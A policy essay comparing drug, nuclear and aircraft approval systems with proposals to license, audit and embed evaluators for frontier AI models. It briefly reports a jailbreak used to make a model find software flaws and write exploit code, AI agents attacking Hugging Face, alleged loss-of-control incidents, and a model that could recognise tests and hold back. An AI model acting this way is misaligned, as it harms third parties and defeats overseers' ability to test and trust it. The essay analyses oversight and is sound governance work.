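In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, thought the evidence of safety was poor. Each time she declared the application incomplete, the company had to resubmit it and the 60-day review period began again. She was still asking for more data in late 1961, when doctors abroad connected the drug with severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed thousands of babies worldwide but only 17 in the United States. If a less stubborn reviewer had let the deadline pass, the American figure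 would have been much higher.

Some of those 17 mothers had received thalidomide from American doctors, although it was never sold in the United States. Richardson-Merrell had handed out more than 2.5 million tablets to over a thousand doctors as an experimental drug, and the 1938 law put few limits on experiments.

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 dealt with both weaknesses. Companies now had to show through controlled trials that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA gained more authority over the trials and had to approve each drug explicitly.

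| Law | What the maker had to do before selling a new drug | If the FDA did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Label it truthfully | The drug went on sale |
| 1938 | Submit evidence of safety and wait 60 days | The drug went on sale |
| 1962 | Submit evidence that it is safe and works, and wait for approval | The drug stayed off the market |

### From trial application to approval

Before testing a new drug on people, a company today studies it in the laboratory and in animals. It then sends the FDA the results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. The trial can begin if the FDA does not object within 30 days and an ethics board agrees. To prevent a trial, the FDA must still object, as it had to do to prevent a drug's sale under the 1938 law.

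Phase 1 usually involves between 20 and 80 people, often healthy volunteers, and looks for side effects and a tolerable dose. Phase 2 tries the drug on up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 may enrol several thousand, and typically compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. Before a phase 3 trial starts, the company names its main endpoint, the result that will count as success, such as fewer deaths within a year. It can't switch to a more favourable endpoint after seeing the data. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market.

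The company then applies for approval. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting the application for review, or six months for urgent ones. It either approves the drug for a stated use or tells the company what is missing. It can withdraw approval later.

The FDA can also impose a clinical hold at any point during the trials. Under a hold, the company can't start a proposed trial, or must stop recruiting patients for an ongoing one and usually stop giving patients the drug. The grounds, set out in published regulations, include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, but the FDA can also impose a hold simply because the company has supplied too little information to judge the risk. An official can impose a hold by telephone but must explain it in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to reply,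 and the trial can't go ahead until the FDA agrees.

A hold doesn't guarantee that anyone finds the real problem. In July 2016 the FDA stopped a trial of a leukaemia treatment made by Juno Therapeutics after three patients died from brain swelling. Juno blamed a chemotherapy drug it had recently added and offered to remove it, and the FDA lifted the hold within about a week. That November two more patients died, and Juno later abandoned the treatment.

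### Shared standards and separate decisions

Drug companies used to repeat tests and rewrite applications for each country. In 1990 regulators and industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) to reduce this work. Others have joined since, including China's regulator in 2017.

Experts from regulators and companies draft each ICH guideline together. The regulators then consult the public in their own countries, and only regulators vote on the final text. Each regulator implements it under its own law. One result is the Common Technical Document, a standard format for applications. Four of its five parts are essentially the same everywhere, and the other covers local requirements.

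The common format saves companies work, but the members can still disagree about whether to approve a drug. In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, because it cleared protein deposits from the brain and the agency thought this was reasonably likely to help patients. That December the European Medicines Agency's expert committee considered much the same trials and recommended refusal, because nobody had shown that clearing the deposits improved patients' lives.

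OpenAI has suggested something similar for AI. The company thinks international standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Countries could then agree on how to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, even if they disagreed about how much help is too much. But every founding member of the ICH already had a regulator that could refuse a drug. A common application for AI models would achieve much less in a country where no authority has to approve them.

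### The costs of wrong approvals and wrong refusals

An approval rule can fail by letting a dangerous product through or by keeping a safe one out. The following example is invented. Of 100 products, 2 are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly stops 10% of the safe ones. The average results are:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 1.6 | 9.8 | 11.4 |
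| Allowed | 0.4 | 88.2 | 88.6 |

The test cuts the share of dangerous products on the market from 2% to less than 0.5%, but about six out of every seven products it stops are safe (9.8 safe products for every 1.6 dangerous ones). It is therefore worthwhile if a dangerous product does at least six times as much harm as a safe one does good. A model that could help someone start a pandemic would easily meet that condition, but one that occasionally gives bad cooking advice would not.

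A second test of the stopped products, equally accurate and independent of the first, would release about 8.8 of the 9.8 safe ones, but also 0.3 of the dangerous ones. If both tests had the same flaw, the second would add little.

Now suppose the regulator has no time to test 20 of the 100 products. Under a rule like that of 1938, all 20 go on sale, including an average of 0.4 dangerous ones, while under a rule like that of 1962, all 20 are held back, including an average of 19.6 safe ones. The burden of proof matters most when a regulator is short of staff or evidence, as a new AI regulator probably would be.

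Officials also have a personal reason to be too cautious. If they approve a drug like thalidomide, newspapers print photographs of the victims. When a patient dies while a drug that could have helped is still under review, usually neither the patient nor the newspapers hear of the drug.

In the 1970s the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many drugs reached British patients years before they reached Americans, a delay he called the "drug lag". He estimated that practolol, a heart drug not available in the United States, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew the tablets in Britain in 1975. The drug lag probably led to many deaths by delaying other heart drugs, though it also protected Americans from practolol's side effects.

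In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell from about 40 before the 1962 law to about 16 after it, and he blamed the law for the fall. He estimated that Americans avoided wasting money on some useless drugs but lost the benefit of many more good ones, for a net loss equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on everything they spent on medicines.

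Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and also fell in other countries. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain. Over the 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and threefold in Britain, which suggests that the law caused a good part of the American decline but not all of it. Peltzman also valued drugs by what people were willing to pay for them. This was a poor guide because patients and doctors often couldn't tell whether a drug worked. When the government reviewed the drugs it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962, it judged about 1,000 of roughly 3,400 products ineffective.

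Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency has promised to meet deadlines. Reviews became much faster. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. This is a reason to be careful with a fixed limit like the 30 days in Hassabis's plan for AI. Hiring more reviewers can shorten the wait without the same risk.

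People who oppose AI licences often mention nuclear power. American utilities cancelled more than 100 planned reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, as costs rose sharply and safety rules multiplied. A company needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it, so it could spend billions before learning whether it would get the second. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially, largely because local governments refused to take part in its evacuation plan.

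Licensing was only one of the causes. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made slow projects very expensive. France licensed its reactors too, but it used a few standard designs and built more than 50 in about two decades. Still, refusing a license can do harm even when it prevents an accident. In this case, much of the replacement electricity came from coal, whose pollution kills people every year.

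### Licences for frontier models

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that he favoured a licensing agency for the most capable AI models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included a licensing body. By then, Markus Anderljung and colleagues had set out a detailed case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They compared a licence to release a model with drug approval, since a developer would have to meet safety standards before selling. Because a model can be stolen or used internally before release, they also suggested a licence for development, which could require good security and a risk assessment before each large training run.

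The United States has a precedent for licensing work that comes before any sale. Most people there who possess certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules and accept inspections, even if they never intend to sell anything.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted licences only for the riskiest AI work, and only if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and milder rules looked inadequate. They warned that regulating too early could lock in bad rules and that heavy paperwork could protect large companies from new competitors. It is harder to argue in 2026 than it was in 2023 that such evidence is lacking, now that OpenAI's agents have attacked another company.

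*Certified Safe* sets out the steps for approving a model. A developer that plans to use more than a certain amount of training compute would need authorisation before starting. During training, the regulator would monitor the model's abilities and list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. The developer would then run those experiments on the finished model. If the model passed, the regulator would specify how the developer could release it and which safety measures had to continue. Setting the requirements before the model is finished should reduce the risk of an expensive surprise like Shoreham. Amodei has proposed a power to block a model's training or release, which would also need a similar procedure.

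The report also lists serious obstacles. A company might use a model internally without permission, and nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments for all of them. Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell discuss other obstacles in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on required experiments, and doubt that simply copying the medicines system would suit frontier AI. The product is hard to define when one company trains a model, another modifies it and a third puts it into an app. Some of the harms are so unfamiliar that nobody can sensibly estimate their probability, and they can spread to people who never used the model. Carpenter and Ezell suggest learning from lighter regulation and better tests before relying on approval.

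### Where the comparison with medicines fails

Drug trials work because a few thousand volunteers can stand in for millions of later patients. If none of n volunteers has a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases therefore suggests that fewer than one patient in 1,000 will have it.

That is useful for a drug, but much less useful for a model whose main danger is a rare malicious user. If one user in a million wanted to build a biological weapon, a trial with 3,000 users would have about a 0.3% chance of including one. The trial would almost certainly go well whether or not the model was dangerous. Examiners have to imitate the criminal instead, and they may be less patient or inventive than a real one. The victims would also be people who had never agreed to take part.

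A small trial of a model can also turn into a general release, because model weights, unlike the tablets in a drug trial, are easy to copy. Meta gave selected researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

Permission to sell also comes too late to prevent harm during training or testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The clinical hold is therefore a better model for AI than final approval. An AI regulator with a similar power could stop a training run or a risky test if the developer had not shown that its containment worked. The regulator would need to know about the run, so a duty to give notice before training would be useful even if permission were automatic.

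Medicines also have endpoints that most doctors accept, such as easier breathing for an asthma drug, although regulators can disagree about them, as they did over aducanumab. A general-purpose model writes poetry, software and legal advice, and no single result could show that it is safe. The AI Now Institute, a research group, thinks FDA-style rules would work best for particular uses of AI, because nobody can list all the possible harms of the underlying model in advance. Regulators could manage the approval of an AI tool that reads X-rays, but that would not address the fear that the tool's maker might lose control of its largest model.

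Finally, a tablet stays the same after approval, but users can train a model further, connect it to new tools or find better ways to prompt it. A model's approval would therefore need to expire or list the changes that require a new test.

### Safety cases

A developer can carry the burden of proof without a standard trial by making a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit a safety case and have the regulator accept it before they could operate. Each operator had to explain the dangers of its own platform and why its precautions were good enough.

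This suits a field without settled endpoints, because the developer chooses the evidence and has to defend the choice. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Suppose a company claims that its model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon. It might argue that:

1. the model failed a set of test tasks;
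2. anyone making a weapon would have to do something at least as hard;
3. the model was trying its best.

If the model can recognise a test and hold back, the third step fails and the conclusion no longer follows, however many tests the company ran. A reviewer can see where to look when the steps are written out.

A safety case can also make a weak argument look rigorous. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the work as paperwork.

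On 28 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

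The guidelines include a defence against the Nimrod problem. Someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team must answer it, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a similar rule from August, under which staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

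The September guidelines did not cover the use or sale of a model, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. This goes further than medicines law, which barely regulates how a company uses its own discoveries internally. But the people who can veto a model work for OpenAI and want its models to succeed. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, point out that the food and drug industries long ago lost the right to be the only judges of their products' safety. A government could keep most of OpenAI's procedure but require an outside authority to accept the safety case before training continued.

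### The Fable 5 order

The American government's order of 12 June 2026 stopped two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without any approval process. Anthropic had released them three days earlier, Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards and only for selected cybersecurity partners. The order barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models. The company shut out all users because it couldn't check their nationality in real time.

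The government did not publish the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, it probably rested on a 2018 export law that lets the Department of Commerce tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The department has often done this for sales of chips to China, but never on anything like this scale. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also called it unprecedented to apply export law to the mere use of a model.

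In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It later emerged that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards, and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including some from its competitors, and reported that they could do the same.

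Whether Fable 5 should have failed therefore depends on the test. If a model fails whenever someone can get past its safeguards, Fable 5 failed, and Anthropic says every other company's model would too. If it fails only when the jailbreak gives an attacker something not already available elsewhere, Fable 5 passed on Anthropic's evidence. Officials had not announced either test beforehand. They may have had secret information that justified the order, and a government that fears an imminent cyberattack can't wait for a committee to agree on a definition. But the public has had to rely mostly on the account of Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted.

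The government lifted it on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests. Anthropic had accepted more wrong refusals to get fewer wrong approvals, and no public rule set an acceptable number of either.

Anthropic wrote that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak, and began to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The standard would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to find. The score could become the endpoint that was missing in June, but Anthropic did not propose a level at which a government should withdraw a model. Companies that sell models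 should probably not choose that level alone.

A law could borrow from the clinical hold and still let officials act within hours. It would list the grounds for an emergency stop, require officials to give the company written reasons, in confidence if necessary, and set a deadline for them to answer the company's response. The deadlines would have to be shorter than those for medicines, because the FDA can take 30 days to put its reasons in writing and the Fable 5 order lasted 18 days in total.

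## Deciding who examines: the certification of aircraft

A medicines regulator judges the results of trials that the drug company runs. Aviation regulators rely on the manufacturer even more. In the United States, Boeing's employees test a new aircraft and also decide, on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whether it has passed many of the tests. Anthropic modeled its June 2026 AI proposal on the FAA, and the proposal would allow either public or private examiners. Aviation has combined the two for decades, and two crashes showed how this can fail.

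### The three certificates

An airliner needs three kinds of certificate. The type certificate covers the design. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on which safety rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each one, by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. The production certificate covers the factory, which must be able to build accurate copies of the approved design. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is fit to fly.

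Under the rules for large aircraft, the more harm a failure could do, the rarer it must be. A "major" failure, which makes the crew's work noticeably harder, may happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" one, which would probably destroy the aircraft, may happen only once in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause it. A fleet that flies a million hours a year could therefore have a particular major failure ten times a year, but a particular catastrophic failure only once in 1,000 years. Whoever decides which class a failure belongs to therefore has a large effect on how safe the aircraft must be.

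### Manufacturers' employees as examiners

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every design, so it delegates some of the work to people at the manufacturers. It used to choose these people itself and deal with them directly. Under rules from 2005, a large manufacturer can run its own unit of examiners. Boeing selected the members of its unit, paid them and managed them. By the late 2010s, the unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

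This arrangement has advantages. The engineers who work on an aircraft every day know it better than any visitor, and like INPO's reviewers at nuclear plants, they know where problems are likely to be. The arrangement also saves public money. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that taking all the work back would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The FAA could keep any decision for itself, so in theory it could concentrate on the most dangerous parts of a design, provided it knew which parts those were.

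### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus. It asked the FAA to amend the 737's 1967 type certificate rather than issue a new one, so some parts of the aircraft only had to meet older rules. AI developers would have a similar incentive to describe a new model as an update to an approved one.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the pilots needed it. Boeing therefore had a strong financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change.

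At first the FAA delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing's unit, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The delegated work included the safety assessment of MCAS.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds, let it move the tail about four times as far, and made it depend on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. Boeing did not explain the change to the FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn, and those officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A jury later acquitted the one pilot prosecutors charged.

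Boeing classed a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, not catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds. In 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Investigators for the House of Representatives found that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, but nobody told the agency.

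On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond to such a fault and let the MAX keep flying. In December, the agency's analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way and killed 157 people, bringing the combined death toll to 346.

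China grounded the aircraft first, on 11 March. Indonesia followed that day, and Britain and the European Union on 12 March. The FAA said on 12 March that it had no basis for a grounding, but ordered one the next day after new satellite data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths. It had reason to want evidence that the crashes were connected. Still, the regulator that knew the aircraft best was among the last to act, and grounding it would also have meant admitting that the FAA's own approval might have been wrong.

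FAA engineers might have made the same mistake about pilots' reactions if they had done all the work themselves. Delegation made the mistake harder to find, because the people who knew about the simulator test worked for the company that would lose money if they reported it.

### What Congress changed in 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee whom a large manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf, and assign its own advisers to them. Managers who interfere with these employees face fines, and the law protects whistleblowers at manufacturers. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can change an aircraft's path without a command from the pilot. The agency must review the assumptions behind a new safety-critical feature before it delegates the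 work.

Congress kept delegation but made it harder for a manufacturer to put pressure on its examiners. An expert panel required by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's examiners could still face retaliation. A month earlier, a door plug had blown out of a MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it, a fault in manufacturing rather than design. In response, the FAA capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 a month. Its inspectors were already issuing every MAX's airworthiness certificate, a job the FAA had taken back from Boeing in 2019. The FAA could respond quickly because it controlled all three certificates.

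### What ICAO can and cannot do

Most countries that fly the MAX had relied largely on the FAA's approval. The Chicago Convention allowed this. The 1944 treaty also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states. ICAO's council of 36 states adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. ICAO now has more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, on subjects from pilots' licences to runway lights.

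A state that cannot or will not meet a standard must notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO tells the other members. This lets countries agree on a standard before all of them are ready to apply it. It also lets states opt out, but they then risk losing recognition of their certificates and licences abroad. Under the treaty, each state must recognise another's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences if the requirements behind them meet or exceed ICAO's minimum. An aircraft whose certificate records that it falls short of a standard needs permission from every foreign country it enters.

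Since 1999 ICAO has also audited states. Its auditors examine the national regulator rather than the aircraft, checking whether the country has adequate aviation laws, enough trained inspectors and a working system for licensing airlines. ICAO publishes the results. Finance has a comparable system of reviews.

ICAO's member states, not ICAO itself, can ground aircraft, close airlines and impose fines, and a poor ICAO audit gives them a reason to do so. In 2015 ICAO published a serious safety concern about Thailand's oversight of its airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the FAA, which runs its own assessments of foreign regulators, downgraded Thailand that December. Thai airlines then could not start new services to the United States until 2025. The European Union goes further and publishes a list of airlines banned from flying there, which sometimes includes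 every airline from a country.

A similar organisation for AI could write tests and audit national regulators, but the power to keep a model off the market would still have to come from its members. They would also need regulators able to disagree with the country that approved the model, as China's aviation regulator did over the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, because otherwise one examiner's mistakes would spread to every country that relied on it.

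### When a firm no longer picks its auditor

Private auditors have a similar problem to a company's own staff if the company hires and pays them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their experiment took place in Gujarat, an Indian state where large polluting factories had to commission a yearly audit of their emissions and send it to the state's pollution board.

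The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups for two years. Factories in the control group continued to choose and pay their auditors. In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

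Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate pollution, when 59% did. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed group were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied.

The factories in that group also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. That is roughly enough to make a factory in the middle of the range cleaner than 58% of the others. The dirtiest factories accounted for most of the reduction, probably because they had the most to fear from an accurate report. The pollution board could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity. Better audits might have achieved much less if the board had no power beyond publishing them.

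The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment and how much from the fee, the repeated measurements or the bonus. The trial also dealt with chimneys, which a second engineer can measure again. An AI evaluator has to make more judgements, such as how hard to push a model or how to score cheating, which gives a paid auditor more room to be generous without lying outright.

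### Company staff and paid auditors in AI

AI companies still do most of the examining themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents developers publish about their models, and finds that 68% were internal. That leaves an average of about two outside evaluations per system card. Some outside evaluators received money from the developers whose models they helped evaluate.

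Company staff can see the most and act fastest. OpenAI's rules let some senior leaders veto a training run. But staff have careers to protect, as Boeing's examiners did. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Whoever is right, a law could explicitly protect communication with outside evaluators, as the 2020 law protects whistleblowers in aviation.

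Anthropic's first paid examiner is the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the work. Anthropic funds it directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would fail. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the company's own requirements and says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine, or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture could perhaps meet that requirement and still want to protect a valuable partnership. Small evaluators may be even more vulnerable, since losing one client could ruin them,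 a danger Tech Policy Press also describes.

Some states have tried to require outside examination by law. Anthropic supported one such bill, Illinois's SB 315, in early 2026, and regards it as a transparency law like those of California and New York. An auditor can help enforce such a law by checking whether a company's published account is true. But the company can still release a dangerous model that it has described truthfully.

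California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, came closer to the FAA's system of delegation. The attorney general would license private bodies to certify AI models, and developers could choose whether to apply. A certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm its model caused. The certifier could withdraw the certificate, which would expose the developer to more lawsuits but wouldn't take the model off the market. Developers would probably pay the certifiers and choose among them, so the certifiers might compete by being lenient. The state would have to watch for this and revoke the licences of certifiers that did it.

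Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, another Californian bill from 2025, would require auditors to register with the state, let people report their misconduct and restrict their financial ties to the companies they audit. These rules address part of the problem in Gujarat, but the company would still pick the auditor, and the bill would not give the auditor power to stop anything.

### Embedded evaluators

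In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised embedded evaluators much the same access as Anthropic's employees, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match this. Such evaluators can examine a model's training as well as the finished model, and they are more likely to notice incidents that the company hasn't reported.

At Anthropic, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its internal risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

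In a separate project that lasted from 12 August to 29 October, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). At those rates, the company would achieve in one year what used to take between almost 16 months and three years.

Readers can do little to narrow that range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The concern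 is fair, because publishing a dangerous method could increase the risk the examiner is there to reduce. A government examiner with security clearance could read the evidence without publishing it, so the public would not have to rely on one nonprofit's word.

METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but judged it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic was not required to act on either finding.

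METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on companies for access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it acknowledged that needing good working relationships had affected the design of the exercise and made it slower to challenge redactions. If METR angers companies, it could lose the access it needs to observe the industry, whereas an auditor in Gujarat who angered a factory lost a fee.

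Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has too few people, some of them have close friends at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors, and the agency that employs them can order the bank to change its practices. Gyges is right about METR's authority, but METR's work is still useful because it gave the public an outside estimate of how fast Anthropic is moving.

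OpenAI announced its own programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo looks for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, METR examines OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce reviews the company's alignment tests. Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

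Apollo's agreement with OpenAI sets detailed limits. Six people from Apollo work at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask them to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. If the same rule had applied at Boeing, an engineer could have told an outsider about the ten-second simulator test, but the outsider would have needed Boeing's confirmation or another source to publish it.

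Critics say this is much less than the employee-like access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to staff (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Mowshowitz, who praises the choice of assessors, also concludes that the programme falls short of the pledge.

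### State institutes

A state institute doesn't depend on developers for money, though it may depend on them for access. America's CAISI tests models by agreement and cannot block their release. Other parts of the government can act on what officials find. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found worrying capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). The public could not easily judge whether this was reasonable, because the government had not published its framework for reviewing frontier models. That September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish it. A secret standard gives companies little guidance and makes political favouritism hard to detect.

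An institute may also hand the testing to a private firm. In February 2025 the American institute, then called the US AISI, chose Scale AI as its first independent evaluator. Scale AI said in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* that building enough testing capacity inside government would be slow and expensive, much as the FAA had argued about aircraft. Four months later Meta, whose models Scale AI might have to test, bought 49% of the company. A government that delegates testing needs a rule for cases where a developer buys a stake in the evaluator.

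The European Commission has the strongest position of any AI examiner described here because it can demand access to a model and restrict its sale in the EU. Courts can also obtain evidence, but usually only after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November over what it described as 80 loss-of-control incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face.

| Examiner | Who pays | What it may see | Can it stop anything? |
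|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | The company | Potentially everything | Yes, if executives give them a veto |
| Paid auditor, such as Accenture | The company | What the contract allows | No |
| Licensed certifier under SB 813 (proposed) | Probably the developer | What it needs for certification | No, but it can withdraw a certificate and the legal protection that comes with it |
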